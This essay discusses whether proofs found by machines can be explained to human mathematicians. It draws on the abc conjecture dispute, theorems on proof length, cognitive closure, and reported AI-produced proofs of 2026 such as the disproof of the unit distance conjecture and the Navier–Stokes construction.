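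In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that some people might never be able to grasp a particular concept. He imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could not understand Gödel's theorem, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Other beings might be as far ahead of ordinary adults as ordinary adults are ahead of these people. Davidson could reply that these people share many beliefs with adults, so the failure is only partial, but those shared beliefs would not enable them to understand the theorem.

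### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Translation can fail even between people who trained in the same field. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a and b with no common factor and their sum, c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, these primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is less than 9, which is unusual. The conjecture is that, for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

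The proof Mochizuki claimed in 2012 relies on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed on his own over two decades. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs that the result follows from the definitions, and reports that he refused to travel abroad to discuss the theory.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the main idea. Take two copies of the whole numbers and link each number in one copy to its Nth power in the other. With N = 2, the link respects multiplication, since 2² × 3² = 6². It does not respect addition, since 2² + 3² is 13, while (2 + 3)² is 25. The theory is supposed to make it possible to compare sizes across the link anyway. Suppose h measures the size of the object under study on a logarithmic scale. The link multiplies h by N, but if the theory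 also shows that the size changes by no more than a small error C, then

Nh ≤ h + C, and so h ≤ C / (N − 1)

This puts a limit on h, and limits of this kind would give the abc conjecture.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018, and according to Inference (2019), neither side convinced the other. Scholze and Stix thought that keeping careful track of how the copies matched would reveal an extra factor large enough to make the final inequality useless. According to Spektrum, Mochizuki replied that they had treated distinct objects as equal. In his view, they had translated the theory into familiar terms and lost the distinction it depended on.

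In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never adequately shows that there is more than one of the structures he compares, and that Scholze and Stix noticed this but wrongly concluded that there could not be more than one.

A Japanese project called LANA has tried to resolve the matter with Lean. Its members include Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the formalisation of Scholze's own theorem, as the ZEN Mathematics Center points out. In July 2026, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reported that the project was still suspending judgement. Many members could not see how the disputed Corollary 3.12 followed from Theorem 3.11, and in particular why two calculations of a volume should be equivalent. They could not tell whether the gap was in the proof or in their own understanding.

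Woit (2026) concluded in his blog post *Various and Sundry* that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had, and that the version published in a journal in 2021 was therefore not a proof. A reader replied with passages from LANA's report. In them, LANA agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix describe would fail, but thinks Mochizuki's argument relies instead on a different compatibility condition, which LANA cannot prove but does not consider obviously false. Woit, who called his own opinion non-expert, answered that this changed nothing important because Mochizuki still had no convincing argument for the step. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field considers the conjecture open.

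Mochizuki himself now wants to use Lean, mainly to communicate. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians won't study the theory until they have confidence in it, and can't gain confidence without a clear summary. When he tells them the logic is simple, they find it inconceivable that such a strong result could follow from it. He reports that his group has written skeletal Lean code for the last part of the disputed step, but the code is not yet ready for general release.

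Such a skeleton would show that the conclusion follows if certain black boxes work as he says. That could help readers find the point of disagreement, but it would not settle a dispute about what is inside one of the boxes.

The dispute has lasted so long partly because readers cannot tell whether the proof is wrong or just badly explained. More study is worthwhile if the proof is correct, but not if it has an irreparable gap. If a machine provided a complete formal proof of an agreed statement, its readers would at least know that there was a valid proof to understand.

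### A program that reasons in human steps

One way to avoid translation is to build a prover that can reason only as people do. Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers described such a program in *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (2017). It solves elementary problems, mostly about distances and open sets. At each stage it chooses from a short list of moves that a mathematician might make, such as expanding a definition or working backwards from the goal. It never works through a long series of options, discarding the failures, because a human would find that unnatural. It turns its steps into ordinary English.

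One of its problems concerns a continuous function f and an open set U, which is a set where every point has some room around it. The task is to show that the points that f sends into U also form an open set. The program's solution runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a point x that f sends into U. Because U is open, it contains every point within some distance η of f(x).
2. We want a distance δ such that f sends every point within δ of x into U.
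3. It is enough for f to send those points to within η of f(x).
4. Because f is continuous, there is a distance that achieves this, and we can take it as δ.

The second line shows readers what remains to be proved, which helps them recover the argument's plan, although it adds nothing to the logic. Because the prose follows the program's actual steps, it both explains the proof and accurately reports the program's reasoning.

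In 2013 Gowers tested the program's writing on readers of his blog. He posted five problems, each with three solutions, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a doctoral student. He first asked for comments on the writing without mentioning that a program had produced any of it, then revealed this and asked readers to pick out the program's solutions. About half of the voters chose correctly, whereas about a third would have done so by guessing.

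The test shows that the program's prose could often pass for a student's, but not how well the program explains, because many of the readers would have known the theorems already and nobody tested what they had learned. The program could make only moves that its designers had recognised as human, which made translation unnecessary but also limited it to routine exercises.

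## Whether some proofs are beyond any human reader

A program that makes only the moves a human would make will find only proofs that people can follow. Other provers have no such restriction, and according to step 7 of the argument, a stronger one may find proofs that no explainer could make people understand. Such a proof might be too long for anyone to read, or it might depend on ideas that no human mind can grasp.

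### No formula limits the length of a proof

No formula can take the length of a theorem and give a limit, however generous, on the length of its shortest proof. This is true of any formal system that can describe what computer programs do and proves nothing false about them. If there were such a formula, a program could determine whether any given program eventually stops by checking every proof up to the limit, which is known to be impossible.

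Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. If one could, someone could use it to build a second program that reads the text of any program and works out whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

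Now suppose there were a computable function B such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most B(n) symbols. To find out whether a program P stops, one could then do the following:

1. Write "P stops" as a statement in the formal system and count its symbols, n.
2. Calculate B(n) and list every string of up to B(n) symbols. The list is enormous but finite.
3. Check whether any string on the list is a proof of the statement.

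If P stops, the statement has a proof, because someone could write out the whole run. At least one proof is then short enough to be on the list, by the assumption about B. If P never stops, the list contains no proof, because the system proves nothing false. The search would therefore give the right answer for every program. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so B cannot exist.

B could have been any function that a program can compute, such as 2ⁿ or one that grows far faster. Whichever function one chooses, some theorems have no proof within the limit. There must be infinitely many of them, because one could cover a finite number of exceptions by raising the limit.

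A method of Kurt Gödel's produces a specific theorem whose proofs are all too long for a human to read. Gödel showed how to write statements of arithmetic that refer to themselves. Call the formal system S, and let G be the statement "G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had a proof that short, checking it within S would also prove G false, so S would contain a contradiction. If S is free of contradictions, then, G has no such proof, which means G is true. G can be proved in S by checking every shorter string and confirming that none is a proof of G. But every proof of G in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

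But the proof of G in the last paragraph takes only a few lines. It assumes that S is free of contradictions, which S itself cannot prove. Adding this assumption to S gives a stronger system in which G has a short proof. The stronger system has its own statement whose shortest proof is as long as G's was in S, and so does every later system built this way.

### Boolos's curious inference

G is an artificial statement that nobody would want to prove for its own sake. The logician George Boolos found an example in 1987 that is easier to picture, and in which the short proof depends on a recognisable concept. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in full. In slightly more familiar notation, it has five premises about a function f and a property D:

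1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, then so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This is obviously right, since 1 has the property, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and anyone who carries on will get to f(5, 5) in the end. The trouble is how long that takes. The first three premises give these values:

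| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), equals 65,536. A tower of five twos is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. The last entry in the table is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger still.

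First-order logic allows statements about all objects but not about all sets of objects. The premises then offer no general way to say "everything that can be reached from 1 by adding 1", so a proof has to get to f(5, 5) mostly step by step. Clever lemmas can skip some steps, but Boolos proved that in the standard first-order system he considered, every derivation of the conclusion still has at least as many symbols as the last entry in the table. He called writing one out "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device.

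Second-order logic also allows statements about all sets of objects, which shortens the proof to about a page. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. N is the set of objects that belong to every inductive set.

1. N is itself inductive, because 1 belongs to every inductive set, and if x belongs to all of them, so does x + 1.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form an inductive set. So everything in N has property D, and it is enough to show that f(5, 5) is in N.
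3. If x is in N, then so is f(1, x). The values of x for which f(1, x) is in N form an inductive set, because f(1, 1) is 2, and adding 1 to x adds 2 to f(1, x).
4. Suppose that for some n, f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same goes for n + 1. It holds at the start, because f(n + 1, 1) is 2. And if f(n + 1, x) is in N, then applying f(n, …) to it gives another member of N, which by premise 3 is f(n + 1, x + 1).
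5. So the values of n for which this works form an inductive set, which includes everything in N, and 5 is in N. Therefore f(5, 5) is in N and has property D.

The proof never calculates f(5, 5). Ketland divides it into fourteen lemmas, which the proof assistant Isabelle checks quickly. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) got a program to find the proof, but only after people had suggested one or two suitable definitions. First-order search alone could not have found it, however long it ran.

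According to *A Lost Proof*, Boolos's example belongs to a family whose first-order proofs exceed any limit on length but which have short higher-order proofs. Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. Arithmetic can be built up in levels, with statements about numbers at the first, sets of numbers at the second, sets of those sets at the third, and so on. As Ketland states Gödel's result, for any computable function g there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof at one level is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the statement's shortest proof at the next level. So going up a level can shorten a proof from a million pages to one, or by any larger factor that a program could calculate.

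### What extreme length can mean

A very long proof may therefore be a sign that somebody lacks a concept. A machine that had learned only first-order reasoning might find no readable proof of Boolos's conclusion, while a better explainer could give one by defining N. Machines that prove theorems in Lean don't have this limitation, because Lean's logic allows statements about sets and sets of sets, but they might still lack other concepts that would shorten their proofs.

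But a proof can be long even in a strong system. The argument about programs that stop applies to second-order arithmetic, to Lean and to any stronger system whose proofs a program can check, so each of them has short theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous. Gödel's result shows that a stronger system shortens some proofs, but other theorems still have enormous ones.

There is also no practical way to tell the two situations apart. Anyone who has one proof could in principle find the shortest in the same system by checking every shorter string. But with 100 different symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100 alone, so the search is infeasible for any proof long enough to be worth shortening.

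It is also hard to say what would make a theorem permanently unreadable, because every theorem has a one-line proof in some system, if only one that includes the theorem as an axiom. Mathematicians won't accept an axiom just to shorten a proof, so what matters is whether a theorem has a short proof from principles they could come to accept on their merits. If a program could list all of those principles, the argument about stopping would apply to the whole collection, and some short theorems would have no readable proof from any of them. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel left open whether the human mind could outdo every such program.

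### 200 terabytes and 10,000 pages

Mathematicians already have proofs that nobody will ever read. One concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers a, b and c, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

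There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, so the computer couldn't try them one by one. Instead, it worked out which colours each choice forced. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, then 5 must be blue, and so 12 and 13 can't both be blue. The record of these deductions takes up about 200 terabytes (Yu and Jia, 2025, *Truth Without Comprehension*), and checking it takes about two days on a computing cluster. Someone who read 30 characters a second without stopping would need more than 200,000 years to read it.

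A smaller problem shows what such a record is like. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that a + b = c never has all three numbers in one colour, where a and b may be equal. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. So 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 5 is blue, because 1 + 4 = 5. That leaves no colour for 3, since 1 + 3 = 4 rules out red and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out blue. The limit is therefore 4 with two colours, and it is 160 with five. Yu and Jia give the size of the five-colour proof as 2 petabytes, ten times the size of the proof for Pythagorean triples.

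People understand part of this result. Issai Schur proved in 1916 that the colouring must eventually fail for any fixed number of colours, and his argument is short. But nobody can explain why five colours fail at 161 and not at 150 or 170. Someone may find a concept that makes the number obvious, or there may be no reason except that the possibilities run out there, in which case there is nothing to know beyond the petabytes of proof.

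The files also show that a record can be compressible and still be unreadable. Anyone could recreate the 200 terabytes by rerunning the original program, which is short enough for a person to read. But a reader of the program still can't see the result without doing the computation.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is long in a different way. The classification sorts these groups into a few infinite families plus 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Around a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, and Yu and Jia estimate that it fills about ten thousand journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein declared it finished in the early 1980s, but the large part on quasithin groups had a gap until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages.

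At five pages a day, which is fast for this material, one person could read the proof in five and a half years. So it is within human reach, unlike a 200-terabyte proof. But mathematicians mostly understand it as a community. Different specialists can explain different parts, and a smaller number know how the parts fit together. An outsider can learn the plan and ask a specialist about any branch of it. This kind of understanding depends on having enough specialists. Several of them have spent decades writing a shorter version, partly because they fear the knowledge would otherwise be lost when they die. Axiom's formal proof of the theorem preserves the certificate whatever happens to the specialists, but a student still needs someone or something to explain the plan.

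Yu and Jia think that machine proofs will be worse than either example, because classical "monster proofs" have lemmas and key insights that people can summarise, while automated proofs often have little discernible structure. They suggest that AI provers may already be producing proofs that nobody could make much shorter. The theorems about proof length don't support this. They establish that some theorems have only long proofs, but not that a prover is likely to come across one. A search may also produce a long proof merely because it stopped at the first one it found, and people have already shortened the first formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

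The length of a formal proof can also be misleading about whether humans can follow the argument. Yu and Jia report that the informal proof of the Kepler conjecture takes a few hundred pages, while the checked version has hundreds of millions of elementary steps. They calculate that a person would need centuries to read those steps, but nobody has to, because the informal proof contains the same argument.

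Yu and Jia propose a principle called *Human Understandability*. For every proof and every reader, there should be an approximation of the proof that requires no more effort than the reader can give and departs no further from the original than she will tolerate. A reader of a huge formal proof might see its main lemmas, with a digital fingerprint in place of each omitted part so that nobody can alter that part unnoticed. This would be a useful way to publish long proofs, but the principle assumes that a suitable approximation exists, which Yu and Jia concede may be false for some proofs. They also concede that nobody has a standard way to measure how much meaning an approximation loses.

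### Thoughts that people may be unable to have

Even a short proof could be out of reach if people can't form the ideas in it. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never reach that property. Rats are presumably closed to much that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to much that people can. McGinn thought it would be odd if human minds had no such limits.

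Jerry Fodor had reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). If a creature's built-in structure limits which concepts it can form, there are thoughts it can't have. Few people doubt that spiders have such limits, and human minds have built-in structure too. Nagel's imaginary people, whose minds stop developing at nine, make the idea more vivid because they can't have some thoughts that other humans can.

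These arguments make it likely that human thought has limits somewhere, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular subject. McGinn had a specific reason for pessimism about his main example, the link between brain and consciousness. People know about the brain through their senses and about consciousness through introspection, and he thought neither could reveal what connects them. Nobody has given a comparable reason for pessimism about any branch of mathematics. The comparison with other animals is also imperfect, because a mathematician, unlike a rat, can read a definition of what they are missing.

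A more concrete limit is how much people can hold in mind at once. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academic staff and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several factors interacted. In a three-way interaction, for example, the effect of one factor depends on a second, and that dependence changes with a third. The participants couldn't break the problem into parts, because every factor affected how the others mattered. They were less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

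If a proof depended on a fact about a hundred things that a reader had to consider together, writing it down might not help her understand it. She could look up any of the hundred on the page, but she would still have to see how they all relate to one another. A machine with a larger working memory might grasp such a fact as easily as people grasp a fact about three things.

People usually handle many items by grouping several into one. Chess masters who glance at a position from a real game can reproduce nearly all of it because they see familiar groups of pieces, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Mathematical concepts group ideas in the same way. A student who has learned what compactness is can treat "finitely many of these intervals are enough" as a single thought. Venkatesh quotes the mathematician Friedhelm Waldhausen, who invited readers frightened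 by the abstract language in one of his papers to rewrite the complete proof of his worst theorem without that language and then try to communicate it to someone.

The limit on working memory therefore applies to material that nobody has organised yet. Organising the material helps with chess positions from real games but not with random ones, and it is unknown which of the two a machine's most difficult proofs will resemble. If they resemble random positions, readers may lack the concepts needed to organise them, which is the missing-concept problem described earlier.

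### Pencil, paper and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. He draws on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. He thinks human thought has crossed a similar threshold, so that other minds might be faster or have more memory, which people can make up for with better tools, but could not have a different kind of understanding. He considers the belief that some things are beyond human understanding not much better than a belief in the supernatural.

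Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a person working on squared paper, with a limited number of states of mind and a limited view of the page. He showed that the simple steps such a person can take are enough to carry out any program. In 1948 he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, and enough discipline, is "in effect a universal machine".

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it sets no limit on time. Suppose a neural network has 100 billion weights and uses each one for a multiplication and an addition for every word it produces. A person who did one operation every ten seconds would need about 60,000 years to produce one word. As Deutsch would reply, she should use a computer, but then the computer does the operations, and whether she understands the result is still an open question.

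Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry take a more moderate view in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They argue that McGinn confuses being unable to represent the correct theory at all with being able to write it down and use it but never finding it intuitive, and that his evidence concerns only intuition. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but we can work out that it has 32 edges, because it has 16 corners with four edges at each, and every edge has two ends. In later work with the physicist Taner Edis, they add that people extend their minds with notation, instruments, computers and one another, so the limits of a single unaided brain are a poor guide to the limits of science.

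This distinction fits machine proofs well. People can represent any formal proof in Lean, so a machine's proof can only be beyond them in the weaker, psychological sense. Such a proof would still not satisfy a mathematician who wants an explanation, because it would lack the understanding that an explanation is meant to provide. On the other hand, people who can't picture a four-dimensional cube can still learn to predict its properties, construct proofs about it and notice when a claim about it looks wrong. On Avigad's account, which identifies understanding with abilities, they understand it quite well. So people can do without ordinary visual intuition, at least when the subject has enough structure to learn from.

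### Following every step

Deutsch's optimism and Turing's pencil would settle the matter if following every step of a proof amounted to understanding it. A proof of about thirty lines is enough to make this doubtful. Groups usually have several axioms, but William McCune used a program called OTTER to show that a single equation will do:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Every group satisfies this, which is easy to check. The product z · z⁻¹ is 1, and (u · y)⁻¹ is y⁻¹ · u⁻¹. The y in front cancels the y⁻¹, which leaves u⁻¹ · x inside the large bracket. Its inverse is x⁻¹ · u, and multiplying by the x at the front gives u.

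The hard part is showing that anything satisfying the equation is a group. The reader can't cancel anything, because cancellation is one of the things to be proved. Venkatesh prints the first three lines of the program's proof and asks whether readers can work out how each leads to the next. The steps are larger than a person would take, and dividing them into substitutions that anyone could check makes the proof unmanageably long. A reader who checked every substitution would know that the equation works, but not why it does when so many similar ones don't.

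The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 with his *Chinese room* thought experiment, which Scientific American's *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* connects with the mechanisation of knowledge. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, so well that people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand language. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, instructions and paper does understand Chinese, but both sides agree that the man doesn't. A mathematician who worked through a machine's reasoning by hand would be in the man's position. Even if the reasoning contained a deep understanding of the theorem, she wouldn't acquire it by carrying out the steps.

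But she could stop and experiment, which Searle's man doesn't do. She could change a premise and see which line fails, or try the argument on a small case, as McKay's readers can with p = 2. That is how people usually get from following a proof to understanding it. But such experiments only reveal something if the proof has enough structure, and it's not clear what she would try with 200 terabytes of forced colours. So universality in Turing's sense is enough for certification, but whether it is enough for explanation remains uncertain.

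### Alephzero

Proofs could also become inaccessible for social reasons, even if people were capable of understanding them. Venkatesh raised this possibility in an earlier essay, through a thought experiment quoted in Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022). A program called Alephzero teaches itself school and college mathematics, then does every exercise in a large series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians download its "children" and run them on their own computers. Venkatesh asked what would happen over the following decade. This was a fantasy in 2022, but that decade may have begun, after the hundreds of papers that OpenAI's model wrote in 2026.

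Much of the discussion has been about what people would find worth proving if a superhuman reasoner existed. According to the Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, Venkatesh's essay draws attention to how mathematicians negotiate and agree on the value of results. If value depends on negotiation, machines and people could come to care about different theorems and develop different concepts to prove them. A speaker at the Collège de France argued instead that a computer that can prove interesting theorems will have to judge for itself what is interesting, and that its judgements, like human ones, will reflect objective features of the network of mathematical statements. If so, its concepts ought to be worth learning.

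The mathematician Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, said that theorems from one field often turn out to be exactly what another field needs, which he put down to the good taste of the people who proved them. He wondered whether this would continue if computers chose the directions of research. If machine-made concepts keep solving problems that people already had, people will have a reason to make the effort to learn them.

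In his later essay, Venkatesh explains why mathematicians' concepts might change even if machines share human taste. Concepts let people fit large arguments into limited minds, and a machine that does the routine work reduces the need for them. He and a co-author once built an elaborate theoretical framework to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the framework, but says they wouldn't have made the effort if a machine could have told them the answer. Mathematicians who grow up with such machines may never develop many of the concepts their teachers relied on, and may instead develop others that are useful for instructing a machine. He thinks this could make mathematicians of today and the near future almost unintelligible to one another.

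It has happened before on a small scale. The Gaussian integers have unique factorisation, as ordinary whole numbers do, and Gauss asked which number systems of a similar type share this property. Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, solved the problem in 1952. He used a set of functions from a textbook that Heinrich Weber had published in 1908. By then, most number theorists preferred a single, more elegant function called j, which contains the same information. Weber had calculated by hand and had good reason to avoid it. At one important point, the value of his function is a solution of

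x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0

while the value of j is a solution of

x³ − 1122662608x² + 270413882112x − 653249011576832 = 0

Heegner's proof made full use of the relations between Weber's functions, which are hard to notice if you think only in terms of the j-function. Mathematicians ignored the proof until after his death, and recognised that it was essentially valid only after others had proved the same result. Venkatesh blames imprecisions in Weber's book and Heegner's position as an outsider, and adds that the style had perhaps gone out of fashion. The proof was not too long or too deep for the number theorists of 1952. Mathematicians could similarly ignore a machine's proof even if they were capable of understanding it.

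## What mathematicians have learned from the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have paid close attention to the machine proofs of 2026, whereas they ignored Heegner's proof for years. Between May and November, AI systems settled, or reportedly settled, several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These results test step 6 of the argument, that a system as good as a human at proof, but different, may be unable to explain itself. For each proof, we can ask who has understood it, how long that took and what helped.

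Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes proofs as more or less *digested*. Digesting a proof means reorganising it, after it has been accepted, until people can understand and reuse it. Torres reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results released on 20 November from most to least digested: a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction; a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations; and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only as Lean code.

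A proof's place in this order is a poor guide to how certain it is. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, although nobody could read it. The Navier–Stokes paper was only 79 pages long, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), nobody had independently checked it when the notes appeared that month, and the numerical part of the proof was still unreleased.

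A proof is easier to digest when its author knows more than the proof contains. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes what Tao calls the "penumbra" of a proof. Over months of failed attempts, a mathematician learns which steps matter and which are technical details, and some of this knowledge gets into the paper. Tao fears that people will lose this knowledge if machines do the work. In an interview with Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, he compared letting machines do the work to having them lift your weights at the gym.

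### A disproof that people could read

The first famous problem that AI solved asks how to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs. Paul Erdős did better in 1946 by rescaling the grid so that a longer distance becomes 1. Since 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, so choosing that distance gives about 8n pairs. 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, is a sum of two squares in four ways, so √1,105 gives about 16n pairs.

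Each additional prime of the right kind doubles the number of pairs but requires a much larger grid. The number of pairs therefore grows faster than n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could reach such a power. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had found an arrangement that does.

In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof. Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, which have two coordinates. The new construction uses number systems with 2f coordinates, where f can be as large as one likes:

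1. Choose the number systems so that a fixed prime, such as 101, splits in each of them into f pairs of mirror-image factors.
2. From each pair, take one factor a times and its mirror image k − a times. There are k + 1 ways to do this for each pair, and so (k + 1)ᶠ combinations.
3. Sort the combinations into classes in such a way that combinations from the same class produce numbers of absolute value 1. There are at most Cᶠ classes, where C does not depend on f. If k is large enough, some class is enormous.
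4. Each number of absolute value 1 is a step of length 1. Take all the points of the system in a bounded region and draw them on the plane by keeping just one pair of coordinates. A typical point has a huge number of others one step away.

Suppose the region contains n = Aᶠ points and each has about Bᶠ others one step away, with B greater than 1. Then the number of pairs is about n × Bᶠ, which equals n^(1 + log B/log A). The exponent is greater than 1 and stays the same as f grows. In Alon and colleagues' example, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

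OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof. So in this case reading the proof convinced people, as it usually does in mathematics. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The proof became simpler as more people read it. The model had used many different primes once each, and had to balance how many it used against the complexity of the number system. Will Sawin read this and noticed that a single prime used many times would be enough. Alon and colleagues call this part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle".

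The model's written reasoning also included some of the motivation behind the proof. A passage quoted by the mathematicians notes that the best arrangements can always be built from algebraic numbers, perhaps enormously complex ones, and suggests that this complexity might be a source of counterexamples. It concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This gives a reader a reason to try the construction, much as McKay's multiplication table does for his sequences. But the record doesn't fully explain why the model used one family of number systems when another would have been slightly simpler. The mathematicians found only a passing mention of "nuisances."

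Gowers, one of the nine, first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to find that it had disproved it. He explains his relief with a measure of difficulty that his research group at Cambridge has discussed. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints from which she could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and she then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

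2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because she could try all 2ᵏ possible series of hints instead of being given the right one. Ten bits of hints therefore save her at most 1,024 attempts.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Gowers argues that this hint should count for more than one bit if it is surprising, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof. If an expert gives the conjecture only a 1 in 32 chance of being false, learning that it is false is worth five bits. Gowers had worked on the problem and had never thought of trying to disprove it. The next hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and Sawin suggested a third, to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and that an expert would need a considerably longer one to reach Larry Guth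 and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of how many different distances n points must produce.

He admits that he is speculating, and the measure depends on which expert receives the hints. But it helps us think about explanation, because the hints are the information the explainer has to add to the expert's knowledge. If the expert needs only a few, the proof is close to what they already know, whether a human or an AI found it.

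Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". He said it showed that number theory has much more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected, but did not introduce the powerful geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

Mathematicians learn even less from some counterexamples, although anyone can check them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place.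 Claude found a map that meets this condition but does send two points to the same place. A student can verify this by calculating the determinant and the map's value at the two points. She would follow every step and be certain of the result, but would have no idea why anyone would think of that map.

### Navier–Stokes: "not written for humans"

The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released on 8 September was much harder to read. About 10,000 agents, or copies of a model working on a task, had spent 88 hours on the problem and produced a 166-page paper with Lean code. The next day, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, at least "on the human side".

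Two weeks after the release, the mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) mostly believed the result because the Lean code compiled. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans" and complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine and how the ideas fitted together. He also thought it could help advance the field after serious rewriting.

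Gómez-Serrano complains about missing signposts, but none of his complaints suggests that the ideas were beyond him. The construction's main strategy is fairly easy to describe. This version of the problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, provided that the force is smooth. One can therefore choose a motion that reaches infinite speed and work out what force it would need, but that force usually stops being smooth when the speed becomes infinite.

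OpenAI's model used a collapsing vortex and added rapid pulses that replace part of the force. Pulses can do this even if their velocities average to zero, because the flow of momentum depends on the square of the velocity. For example, if some fluid moves right at speed 3 and an equal amount moves left at speed 3, the average velocity is zero, but the square is 9 in both directions. The pulses therefore transport momentum without moving any fluid overall. Further corrections make the remaining force smooth.

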